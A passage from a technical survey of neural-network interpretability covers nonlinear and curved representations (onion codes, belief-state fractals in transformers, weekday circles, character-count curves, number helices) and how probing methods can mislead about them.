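Linear maps can also miss a representation that the network uses. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. The network had to hold the whole sequence in one activation vector.

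With a direction for every combination of symbol and position, the network would need hundreds of directions. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 neurons, instead used the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared and stored its position as a magnitude. Csordás and colleagues built a toy version in which each symbol is added at 0.4 times the strength of the one before. If a and b are perpendicular unit vectors for two symbols, the sequence b, a, b becomes

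b + 0.4a + 0.16b = 1.16b + 0.4a

The strongest symbol is b, so the network outputs b first. It then receives its own output as input and subtracts b at full strength, which leaves 0.4a + 0.16b. Now a is strongest, so the network outputs a and subtracts 0.4a, which leaves 0.16b, and the last output is b. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time.

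A linear probe cannot read the third symbol directly. For sequences of three a's and b's, the strength of b can take eight values:

| Strength of b | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third symbol | a | b | a | b | a | b | a | b |

The answer alternates as the strength of b increases, so no single threshold on that strength separates the two symbols. The strength of a does not help, since it is always 1.56 minus that of b. In a tensor product representation, this means all the positions share one role dimension, which makes unbinding impossible. The total strength of b is itself a linear feature, so one could call the code linear by relabelling, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, but that total is not the variable the task requires.

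To test the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues tried to change one symbol in memory and see whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. One edit replaced the part of the activation in a separate linear subspace for each position. Another used a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The onion edit added the new symbol's vector minus the old one's, multiplied by a scale s that depends on the position j:

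s = gγʲ + βj + b

Each neuron has its own learned g, γ, β and b. The table gives the accuracy of the three edits and of a linear probe that reads the whole sequence.

| Neurons | Edit by position | Edit by pair | Onion edit | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

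A standard nonlinear probe scored only 4% on the 64-neuron networks, even though the networks repeated 97% of sequences correctly. A probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time also scored 97%. A low score from an ordinary probe, even a nonlinear one, can therefore mean that the probe has the wrong form.

The onion edit is nonlinear in Sutter and colleagues' sense, but it is a highly restricted map. Its accuracy on the 64-neuron networks fell to 21% when Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential change in scale. It reached only 41% on networks of the same size that were trained to repeat sequences without seeing their own output, and so cannot peel off layers in this way. A linear probe read 89% of those networks' sequences.

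However, the onion edit also works on the large networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because those networks close their input gates one after another as they read, a pattern that a change of scale can imitate. The edit's success alone therefore does not show that a network uses an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues found onion representations only in small recurrent networks and did not test transformers.

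Symbol and position are both discrete, but the network stores position as a magnitude, which could take any value. A regression that treated this magnitude as continuous would correctly describe how the network encodes position, but would wrongly imply that position itself is continuous.

### Comparing candidate shapes

Newer probes leave more of the shape open. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from a list of candidates, such as a line, a circle and a set of clusters. Each candidate specifies how far apart two activations should be, given their labels y. For dates, y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and δ is the difference between two labels:

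- line: d = |δ|
- circle: d = 2 sin(π min(|δ|, 1 − |δ|))
- clusters: d = 0 if the labels are equal, and 1 otherwise

For each candidate, the method finds the linear map W that brings the distances between mapped activations as close as possible to d. It then measures the remaining error on new activations, called stress:

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

The method selects the candidate with the lowest stress. Tiblias and colleagues applied it to language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that give dates for three people, followed by a question about them. When the question was who did something first, the activations at the end of the prompt usually arranged the dates in a circle. When the question was who did something in a given season, the activations there formed clusters. A model can therefore represent the same dates in different shapes depending on the question.

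The models also seem to use the subspaces that the method finds. Adding noise to these subspaces in the first layer reduced accuracy, while adding the same noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

Here, though, "clusters" means only clusters that are all equally far apart. The seven separate points on a circle don't meet this condition, but their distances exactly match those of the circle candidate, so their stress as a circle is 0. The even circle also scores 0, so the method cannot distinguish the two.

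The number of dimensions a probe uses can also affect which shape fits best. Tiblias and colleagues mapped activations to three dimensions, where at most four points can be equally far apart. A network with one neuron per day of the week has seven equidistant activations, which is impossible in three dimensions. A linear map can still place them on a circle, so the circle would fit better. This problem does not affect the four seasons, and Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions.

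The method can compare only the shapes on its list, and their scores were often close. Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to clearly identify the best-scoring shapes, and they suggest that a model may hold several shapes at once. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the order and spacing of values than about gaps between them.

### Learning the shape from the data

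The Manifold Probe of Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, has no list of candidates. An ordinary regression predicts a fixed target, such as the year z in which a song came out. Modell's probe also learns the target, a function f(z), by minimising

Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)² dz

The first term is the prediction error, and the second keeps the weights small. The third penalises functions that bend sharply. To rule out the trivial solution f = 0, f must have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. After finding the function that is easiest to read, the probe looks for another one uncorrelated with it, and so on. It then fits a direction uₖ for each function fₖ, which gives a curve through activation space:

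φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell tested the probe on the language model Llama 2-7b, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The easiest function to read was close to the year itself, but the probe could also read several others. After a rotation that made each function close to zero over most of its range, the first five approximately separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. A similar analysis of 17,381 places in the United States produced functions that picked out individual states.

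Modell also steered the model by adding 100φ(z) to the activation at the end of a title. This raised the probability that the model would give a release date within two years of the target z. The effect varied with the target year and the layer, dropping sharply after layer 15 and disappearing by layer 20. The curve therefore has some influence on the model's answers.

But the seven decades, like the seven arcs, could be stretches of one continuous curve. A linear probe can separate stretches of a smooth curve that bends through enough dimensions, even if the activations lie along it without gaps. The rotation also favours functions that are large over a short stretch and near zero elsewhere, which helps produce features that look like decades.

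The probe can also make the opposite error and tend to show a gradual transition where the model switches abruptly from one decade to the next, because Modell builds f from smooth functions and penalizes bending. Modell notes that the method can use other building blocks and penalties. A separate building block for each year, without the penalty on bending, would let jumps appear, but each year would then need enough examples of its own. Modell already expects the probe to need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models.

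## Networks trained on hidden Markov processes

Researchers cannot use a probe to find values between the days of the week if their data contain only seven days. They can avoid this problem by designing the process that generates the data. A hidden Markov process, for example, has a finite set of discrete states, but predicting its symbols as well as possible requires tracking the probability of each state, which varies continuously.

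### The belief update

At each step, a hidden Markov process is in one of its states. The state emits a symbol at random, and the process then moves at random to its next state, which may be the same one. The probabilities for both depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows the rules of the process, assigns to the states given the symbols so far.

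Let bᵢ be the probability that the process is in state i just before it emits a symbol. Let Eᵢ(x) be the probability that state i emits symbol x, and Tᵢⱼ the probability of moving from state i to state j. When x appears, the observer updates the belief in three steps:

1. Multiply each probability by the likelihood of the symbol. The product bᵢEᵢ(x) is the probability that the state is i and the symbol is x.
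2. Normalise. By Bayes' rule, dividing each product by the sum of all of them gives the probability cᵢ of state i given the symbol.
3. Apply the transitions. The new belief is b′ⱼ = Σ cᵢTᵢⱼ, summed over all states i.

The observer needs only its old belief and the new symbol to form its new belief, because the future of the process depends on the past only through the current state.

Suppose there are two states, A and B. Each persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own symbol, a or b, with probability 0.8. If p is the belief in A, seeing an a changes it to

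p′ = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

Starting from 0.5, the products for A and B are 0.4 and 0.1. Normalising gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the transitions give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Carrying on in the same way gives these values:

| Symbols so far | Belief in A | Symbols so far | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.740 | aab | 0.547 |
| aa | 0.835 | aba | 0.702 |
| ab | 0.433 | abb | 0.228 |
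| aaa | 0.862 | baa | 0.772 |

The eight possible sequences of three symbols lead to eight different beliefs, none of which occurred earlier. The order of the symbols matters as well as how many of each there are, since aab, aba and baa all give different values. As sequences get longer, the possible beliefs fill the whole range from 0.128 to 0.872. The next symbol is a with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so different beliefs give different predictions. By the behavioural definition of state, an exact predictor of this two-state process therefore has infinitely many states.

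With clearer symbols, the range of possible beliefs has gaps. If each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.95, the belief eventually lies between 0.652 and 0.895 after an a, and between 0.105 and 0.348 after a b. The next symbol maps both ranges, and the gap between them, into one of these ranges. Each range therefore has its own gap, and this repeats at ever smaller scales, so the set of possible beliefs is a fractal.

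### A triangle of beliefs

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such a pattern in a small transformer trained on a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own symbol with probability 0.85.

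Three probabilities that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three. In Mess3, every symbol maps the triangle of beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and it read up to ten symbols. Shai and colleagues computed the exact belief b for every possible input and fitted a linear regression from the final activation x:

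b ≈ Wx + c

The predicted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

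### Different beliefs with the same prediction

A simpler possible explanation of the Mess3 result is that the fractal in the network's final layer is little more than its output, the next-symbol probabilities it has to compute anyway. If the belief in a state is q, the probability that that state's symbol comes next is 0.114 + 0.659q, so the beliefs and the next-symbol probabilities form the same pattern apart from scale and position.

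Distinguishing a representation of beliefs about the hidden state from one of next-symbol predictions requires different beliefs that give the same prediction. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. After 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both beliefs therefore give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next symbol. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 following 01, and has a 0.75 probability of being 1 following 10. A predictor that merged the two beliefs would predict this later symbol less accurately.

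To test whether a network represents more than its next-symbol predictions, the researchers used a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the process's hidden state, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network kept distinctions that affect only later symbols, even though the researchers trained it only to predict the next one.

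The regression worked only when it combined the activations from all layers, perhaps because the last layer can discard information that the next prediction does not need. Optimal prediction does not require a linear representation of the beliefs, since a hand-built transformer solves this task perfectly without one.

The two experiments complement each other because Mess3 has infinitely many beliefs, which match its next-symbol predictions, while the XOR process has only 36 beliefs, which contain information that its next-symbol predictions don't.

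### Whether the network learned and uses the beliefs

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used the original Mess3 network to test whether changing the represented belief changes the output. They moved the activation in small steps towards 496 target beliefs spread over the triangle and compared the network's predictions with the correct ones for each belief. The result depended on how they fitted the directions:

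| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary regression read the beliefs best, but steering with it had almost no effect. The reason is the weight it gives to each principal direction v of the activations. In ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights, this weight for n examples is

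w = cov(v, belief) / (var(v) + λ/n)

In ordinary regression λ is 0, so a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. The ridge probe gives such directions little weight, and steering with it changed the predictions mostly in line with the theory. But Emneby and colleagues edited the activation at the final normalisation step, after which the network does little except convert the activation to output probabilities. A smooth response is expected at that point and does not show how earlier layers use the belief.

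Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, raises a different doubt, about whether a probe's accuracy shows that a network learned the beliefs in training. Linear probes recovered the beliefs well from small transformers trained on four-state processes, with R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but about as well from untrained ones. A probe given only the last four symbols did as well or better, because recent symbols largely determine the belief. In the Mess3 experiment, by contrast, the error fell during training, so the network learned at least the finer detail.

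In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original experiment. The error in reading the beliefs kept falling, roughly as a power of the number of training steps, along with the error in predicting symbols. In a single run ten times longer still, the belief error fell until about 30 million steps, then rose and began to level off. The network may have been approaching a representation close but not identical to the exact beliefs, since a transformer of finite size cannot compute them exactly.

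A network could also predict well by storing recent symbols instead of a belief. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on another three-state process. Its attention focused on a few recent symbols, and its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. Such a network stores a list of discrete symbols, and a regression can recover an approximate belief from that list.

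### How attention limits the update

An observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, while attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out the closest approximation to this belief that such a sum can give. Each earlier symbol adds a separate correction to the starting belief, equal to the change it would cause if it were the only symbol the observer had seen.

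In the two-state process, the belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.74 when the latest symbol is *a*, a correction of 0.24. For an *a* one step further back, the correction is 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192, because the state may have changed since, which weakens the evidence. For *ab*, the sum is 0.5 − 0.24 + 0.192 = 0.452, close to the exact 0.433. For *aaa*, it is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192 + 0.154 = 1.086, which is too large to be a probability; the exact value is 0.862. The sum overshoots because it ignores that the second and third *a*'s partly repeat the evidence from the first.

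Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and found both stages of the calculation. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of separate corrections. The MLP then reshaped it into the fractal of exact beliefs. The match with the sum was closest when states emitted their own symbol with probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

The theory also predicts the attention weights. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the weight on a symbol n steps back should be proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The trained networks' weights closely matched this prediction. When x is above ⅓, 1 − 3x is negative and the predicted weights alternate in sign. At x = 0.5, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so seeing a symbol makes its state less likely one step later and more likely two steps later. Attention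 weights cannot be negative, and networks with one head learned a distorted triangle. With two heads, one handled the positive contributions and the other the negative ones, and the network recovered the correct shape.

### Several hidden variables at once

Most sequences depend on more than one hidden variable. For two independent processes with two states each, a network could represent the joint belief, which consists of four probabilities that sum to one and so needs three dimensions. It could also represent just p and q, the probabilities that each process is in its first state, which needs two. Separate beliefs lose no information as long as the variables remain independent given the symbols, because the joint probabilities are then products such as p × q. For five variables with three states each, the joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10.

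In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested which option transformers learn. They ran five processes in parallel: three copies of Mess3 and two processes of a more general kind, whose hidden state is a continuous three-dimensional vector. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) had already reported linear representations of beliefs for such generalised processes. Each token stood for one combination of the five processes' symbols, which gives 432 tokens, and the individual symbols could not be read from the token itself.

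A linear regression recovered all five beliefs, but it would also have done so from a joint representation, since each separate belief is a sum of joint probabilities. The number of dimensions is a better test, because the predicted number was 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for the joint belief. Covering 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

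The beliefs about the separate processes also lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The researchers varied one process at a time and counted the dimensions needed to describe the resulting activations. The five counts added up to 14, while describing all the activations together took 12 dimensions, so the subspaces overlapped little.

In a further test, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs about the processes depend on each other. If a token is very unlikely under one process, it is probably random, so the observer should also discount what it implies about the other four. Separate beliefs about each process cannot capture this dependence. Still, the networks first settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the share of random tokens. When that share was large, they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted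 better. With 20% random tokens, they stayed close to the separate form. Recurrent networks also tended to represent the beliefs separately, though less clearly at larger sizes.

The code is therefore local across hidden variables, each of which has its own subspace, but distributed across the states of a single variable. The three states of a Mess3 process share two dimensions, like the values of an Othello square arranged on a circle. Shai and colleagues argue that this overlap places beliefs that lead to similar predictions close together. It does not come from a lack of space, as overlap in superposition does.

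### Beliefs in pretrained language models

Large language models also predict hidden Markov sequences well when the sequences first appear in a prompt. Dai and colleagues tested 12 models on 75 processes and found that the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer as the sequences grew longer. No single standard algorithm matched the models in every case.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous hidden variable. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely followed the distribution. Varying the mean from 300 to 700 made the activations trace a smooth curve, and varying the standard deviation produced another.

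A linear classifier identified the correct mean out of nine with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. Its weight vectors changed gradually with the mean, so the researchers could estimate the vector for 350 from its neighbours. This suggests that the means lie along a curve. As with the seven arcs, the classifier's accuracy does not show that the network represents each mean separately.

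They then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along a straight line, the predictions had a mean of 500 but were spread much too widely. Following the curve kept the standard deviation near 100. An observer halfway between the means can either be confident that the mean is 500 or give 300 and 700 equal probability. The second belief also predicts an average of 500, but with a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Steering along the curve is meant to produce the first belief, and we would expect a wider spread from the second. The same ambiguity arises for a model that is unsure between two weekdays.

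The model's predictions also differed from those of an ideal observer who assumes a single fixed distribution. When the mean switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean soon followed, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The ideal observer would average all the numbers and still expect a mean of only 392 after 300 numbers from the new distribution. An observer who expected occasional switches would also adapt quickly, so this difference does not show that the model's inference is poor.

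Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden variables. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in a pretrained language model. Only one candidate had support from both prediction and intervention.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known variable to text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new transformer trained on these documents represented an ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction moderately well, with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any other, reached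 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score does not depend on learning the ring structure.

The two networks differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight states themselves. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text before the first switch so that neighbouring states could not affect the averages. In the network trained on the ring, the true order fitted a circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control network, it fitted no better than average. The circle explained only 38% of the variation between the averages, but the result shows that states can have a geometry separate from that of the beliefs about them.

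### Discrete states and certain boards

Whether the world has discrete states is therefore a separate question from whether a network's representation of them is discrete. X's experiments show this directly. The four hidden states and their transitions were the same throughout, but the symbols identified the states clearly, moderately well or hardly at all. X sorted the activations into four clusters and measured how far the transitions between clusters differed from the true ones:

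| Symbols | Trained network | Untrained network | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately clear | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Ambiguous | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

The clusters roughly followed the hidden states when the symbols were clear, even in an untrained network. When the symbols were ambiguous, the clusters matched the hidden states no better than random labels did, although the trained network's predictions were still close to optimal. Clear symbols also cause the gaps in the two-state example by pushing the beliefs towards certainty, so activations can form clusters even if the network represents a continuous probability.

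Othello is the extreme case because the moves determine the board, so an ideal observer always gives one board a probability of 1. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief states of such a game correspond to its board states. Probing a network on legal games therefore cannot reveal whether it stores the contents of each square or probabilities for them. Othello also could not reveal whether a network tends to represent separate beliefs about the squares rather than a joint belief about the board, because when the whole board is known, the joint distribution is always the product of the distributions for its squares.

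Leaving some moves out of the transcripts would distinguish these possibilities. Several boards would then fit the same transcript, and the ideal observer would have to divide its probability among them. A good predictor would need values between "mine" and "yours" for some squares, and sometimes a record of which squares depend on each other.

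## Circles, helices and curves in language models

Because the hidden variables behind ordinary text are unknown, researchers studying pretrained language models usually start with a familiar ordered concept, such as dates or numbers, and examine how its values are arranged in activation space. The values of several such concepts lie on curves, but this alone does not make the concepts continuous.

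### Weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the first circles with a search that did not target days or months in particular. They used sparse autoencoders trained on activations from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If a concept fills a plane, an autoencoder tends to cover the plane with many directions that have high cosine similarity to each other, so the researchers grouped similar directions into clusters and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. They plotted the results along their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most.

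In one GPT-2 cluster, the weekdays lay in order around a circle. The months and the years of the twentieth century formed circles in two other clusters, and Mistral had circles for days and months. The first principal component mostly measured how strongly the cluster was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone, which looks like a circle when viewed along its axis.

Engels and colleagues checked that these planes were not just pairs of ordinary features. They called a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as one direction for each breed of dog. They scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by how far each was from both cases, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

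They then used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the circles. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it also has the circles.

The intervention used a linear probe fitted to map the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. It moved this point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle's plane therefore contains nearly everything about the starting day that the model needs for its answer.

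Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions between the days, inside the circle and outside it. Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle. But top answers, like the labels for the seven arcs, form sectors whether the underlying probabilities change gradually or suddenly.

In the original plots, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon. To fill the gaps between them, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the activations onto the plane of the unmodified days. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. The researchers took this as evidence that the circle represents continuous time.

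The shifts show that activations can fall between the corners, but they are weaker evidence about what a position there means. A phrase such as "late on Monday" could activate a "Monday" feature strongly and a separate "Tuesday" feature weakly, because Tuesday is about to begin. The sum of those two features would also lie between the corners. Engels and colleagues did not test whether the shifts affect the model's output.

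### Counting characters in a line

A variable with many closely spaced values is a better candidate for a continuous code. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens without their lengths in characters. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

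Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. A linear regression on activations after an early layer still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the averages do not lie along a straight line.

They tested the curve on a prompt with a line limit of about 50 characters, where the last line had 42 and the next word would be "aluminum". The model normally breaks the line there. Subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the one for a different count changed whether it did, even when the edit was confined to the six dimensions. Removing those dimensions hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a line break.

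A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps all the activations at a similar length and still separates neighbouring counts. Two simpler codes would have serious drawbacks. A code with one dimension per count would need 150 dimensions for a single quantity, and a slightly wrong estimate would look nothing like the right one. If all counts shared one dimension, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the activation for 150 would have to be much longer than the one for 1. Transformers normalise the length of their activations, which would squeeze the large counts together.

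The curve also lets the model compare two quantities. An attention head scores each earlier position by applying one linear map to the current activation and another to the earlier activation, then taking their dot product. If the current count i and the line width k were each represented by a single number, this score would be proportional to i × k. That product is 2,000 at character 40 of a 50-character line, with 10 characters left, and 9,000 at character 60 of a 150-character line, with 90 left, so a high score would not indicate that the end of the line is near.

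On a circle, the comparison works. Suppose that count i lies at the angle ωi and width k at the angle ωk, where ω is a constant. If the head's linear maps rotate the first by an extra ωε, the dot product becomes

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

This is largest when exactly ε characters remain on the line, whatever its width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do the equivalent with the six-dimensional curve. Before the heads apply their maps, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the vector for a count is almost perfectly aligned with the vector for a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break just before the line is full.

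One such head is not enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve on which each number of remaining characters has its own position. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

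The same character count can also be described by discrete features. A dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder's contained ten of them, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, with wider ranges at higher counts. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where between them the count lies. An activation rebuilt from these ten features stays close to the curve, with slight kinks at each feature's direction. Gurnee and colleagues call this a duality, in which the features and the curve are two descriptions of one object. They prefer the curve where it is known, because describing the computation as interactions between many features imposes what they call a "complexity tax".

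The ten features resemble the large overlapping zones of coarse coding, and having ten of them does not mean the count has ten states. The model probably does not have 150 states either. A probe for the exact count was typically off by about five characters, so activations for 41 and 42 must overlap heavily. The representation seems continuous at that scale, even though the true count is always a whole number.

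This geometry does not extend to every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested three smaller models on the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of code, positions in tables, and the number of digits in a number. For bracket depth and table columns, one dimension captured over 90% of the variation between the average representations of different values. For the number of digits, the averages needed four or five dimensions and showed no clear order. In one model, however, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart, so they mostly distinguished whether any bracket was open, not how many.

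### Number helices and digits

Arithmetic requires more precision than line breaking. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models represent a number a between 0 and 99 as a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, and for each period T the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The linear term with one period would give an ordinary helix, which winds around a circle as it rises. With four periods, it gives a generalised helix. The number 27, for example, is 7/10 of the way around the circle with period 10 and 27/100 of the way around the circle with period 100.

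They tested the fit on addition problems. They ran the language model GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. They then measured how much the score of the right answer rose, and repeated this for other operations:

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
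| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered most of the effect and did better than the nine directions along which the activations vary most. For division and multiplication, it did worse than those directions, so the activations probably contain something the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

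A helix is useful for addition because adding numbers means adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models use a method called the Clock algorithm, first found in small networks trained on modular addition. Attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, and MLPs combine them into the helix for a + b. For each period, this amounts to the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

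and the matching one for the sine.

Whole numbers occupy only a few points on most of these circles. With period 2, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and the sine is always 0, so the "circle" is a two-valued variable. The circle with period 5 has five points and the one with period 10 has ten, one for each possible last digit. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a similar arrangement in a small transformer trained to multiply, which placed the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism. Combining the two parities with the five possible remainders after division by 5 gives this shape.

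Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe how language models encode numbers in terms of digits. They noticed that when Llama 3 8B adds several numbers, its mistakes are often far from the answer in value but differ from it in only one digit. If the answer is 833, for example, the model might give 633 or 823 rather than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit.

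They therefore trained a separate circular probe for each digit, using the numbers up to 2,000. In base 10, the probes read all the digits of a new number correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than about 20%, and a single circular probe for the whole number was correct less than 1% of the time. Storing digits separately might be useful because it resists noise. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 if the model stores the value as one quantity, but is too small to change any of the digits if it stores them separately.

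Editing the digits worked only partly. Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model gave the exact intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit based on a linear probe for the number's value succeeded less than 1% of the time. However, the low success rates suggest that the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

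The two accounts are the same for the last digit, because the digit code's circle for it is the helix's circle with period 10. They differ for the tens digit. On the helix's circle with period 100, each step of one moves the point by 3.6°, so 29 and 30 are close together. In a digit code, all the numbers from 20 to 29 share one point on the tens circle, and the point jumps by 36° at 30.

The evidence does not settle which account is right. As with the seven arcs, a linear probe can read the tens digit perfectly from a smooth circle if there is no noise. The preference for base 10 rules out a plain number line but fits both accounts. Errors of exactly 10 or 100 also fit both. A direct test would compare the step from 29 to 30 with the step from 28 to 29.

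### Adding months in base 10

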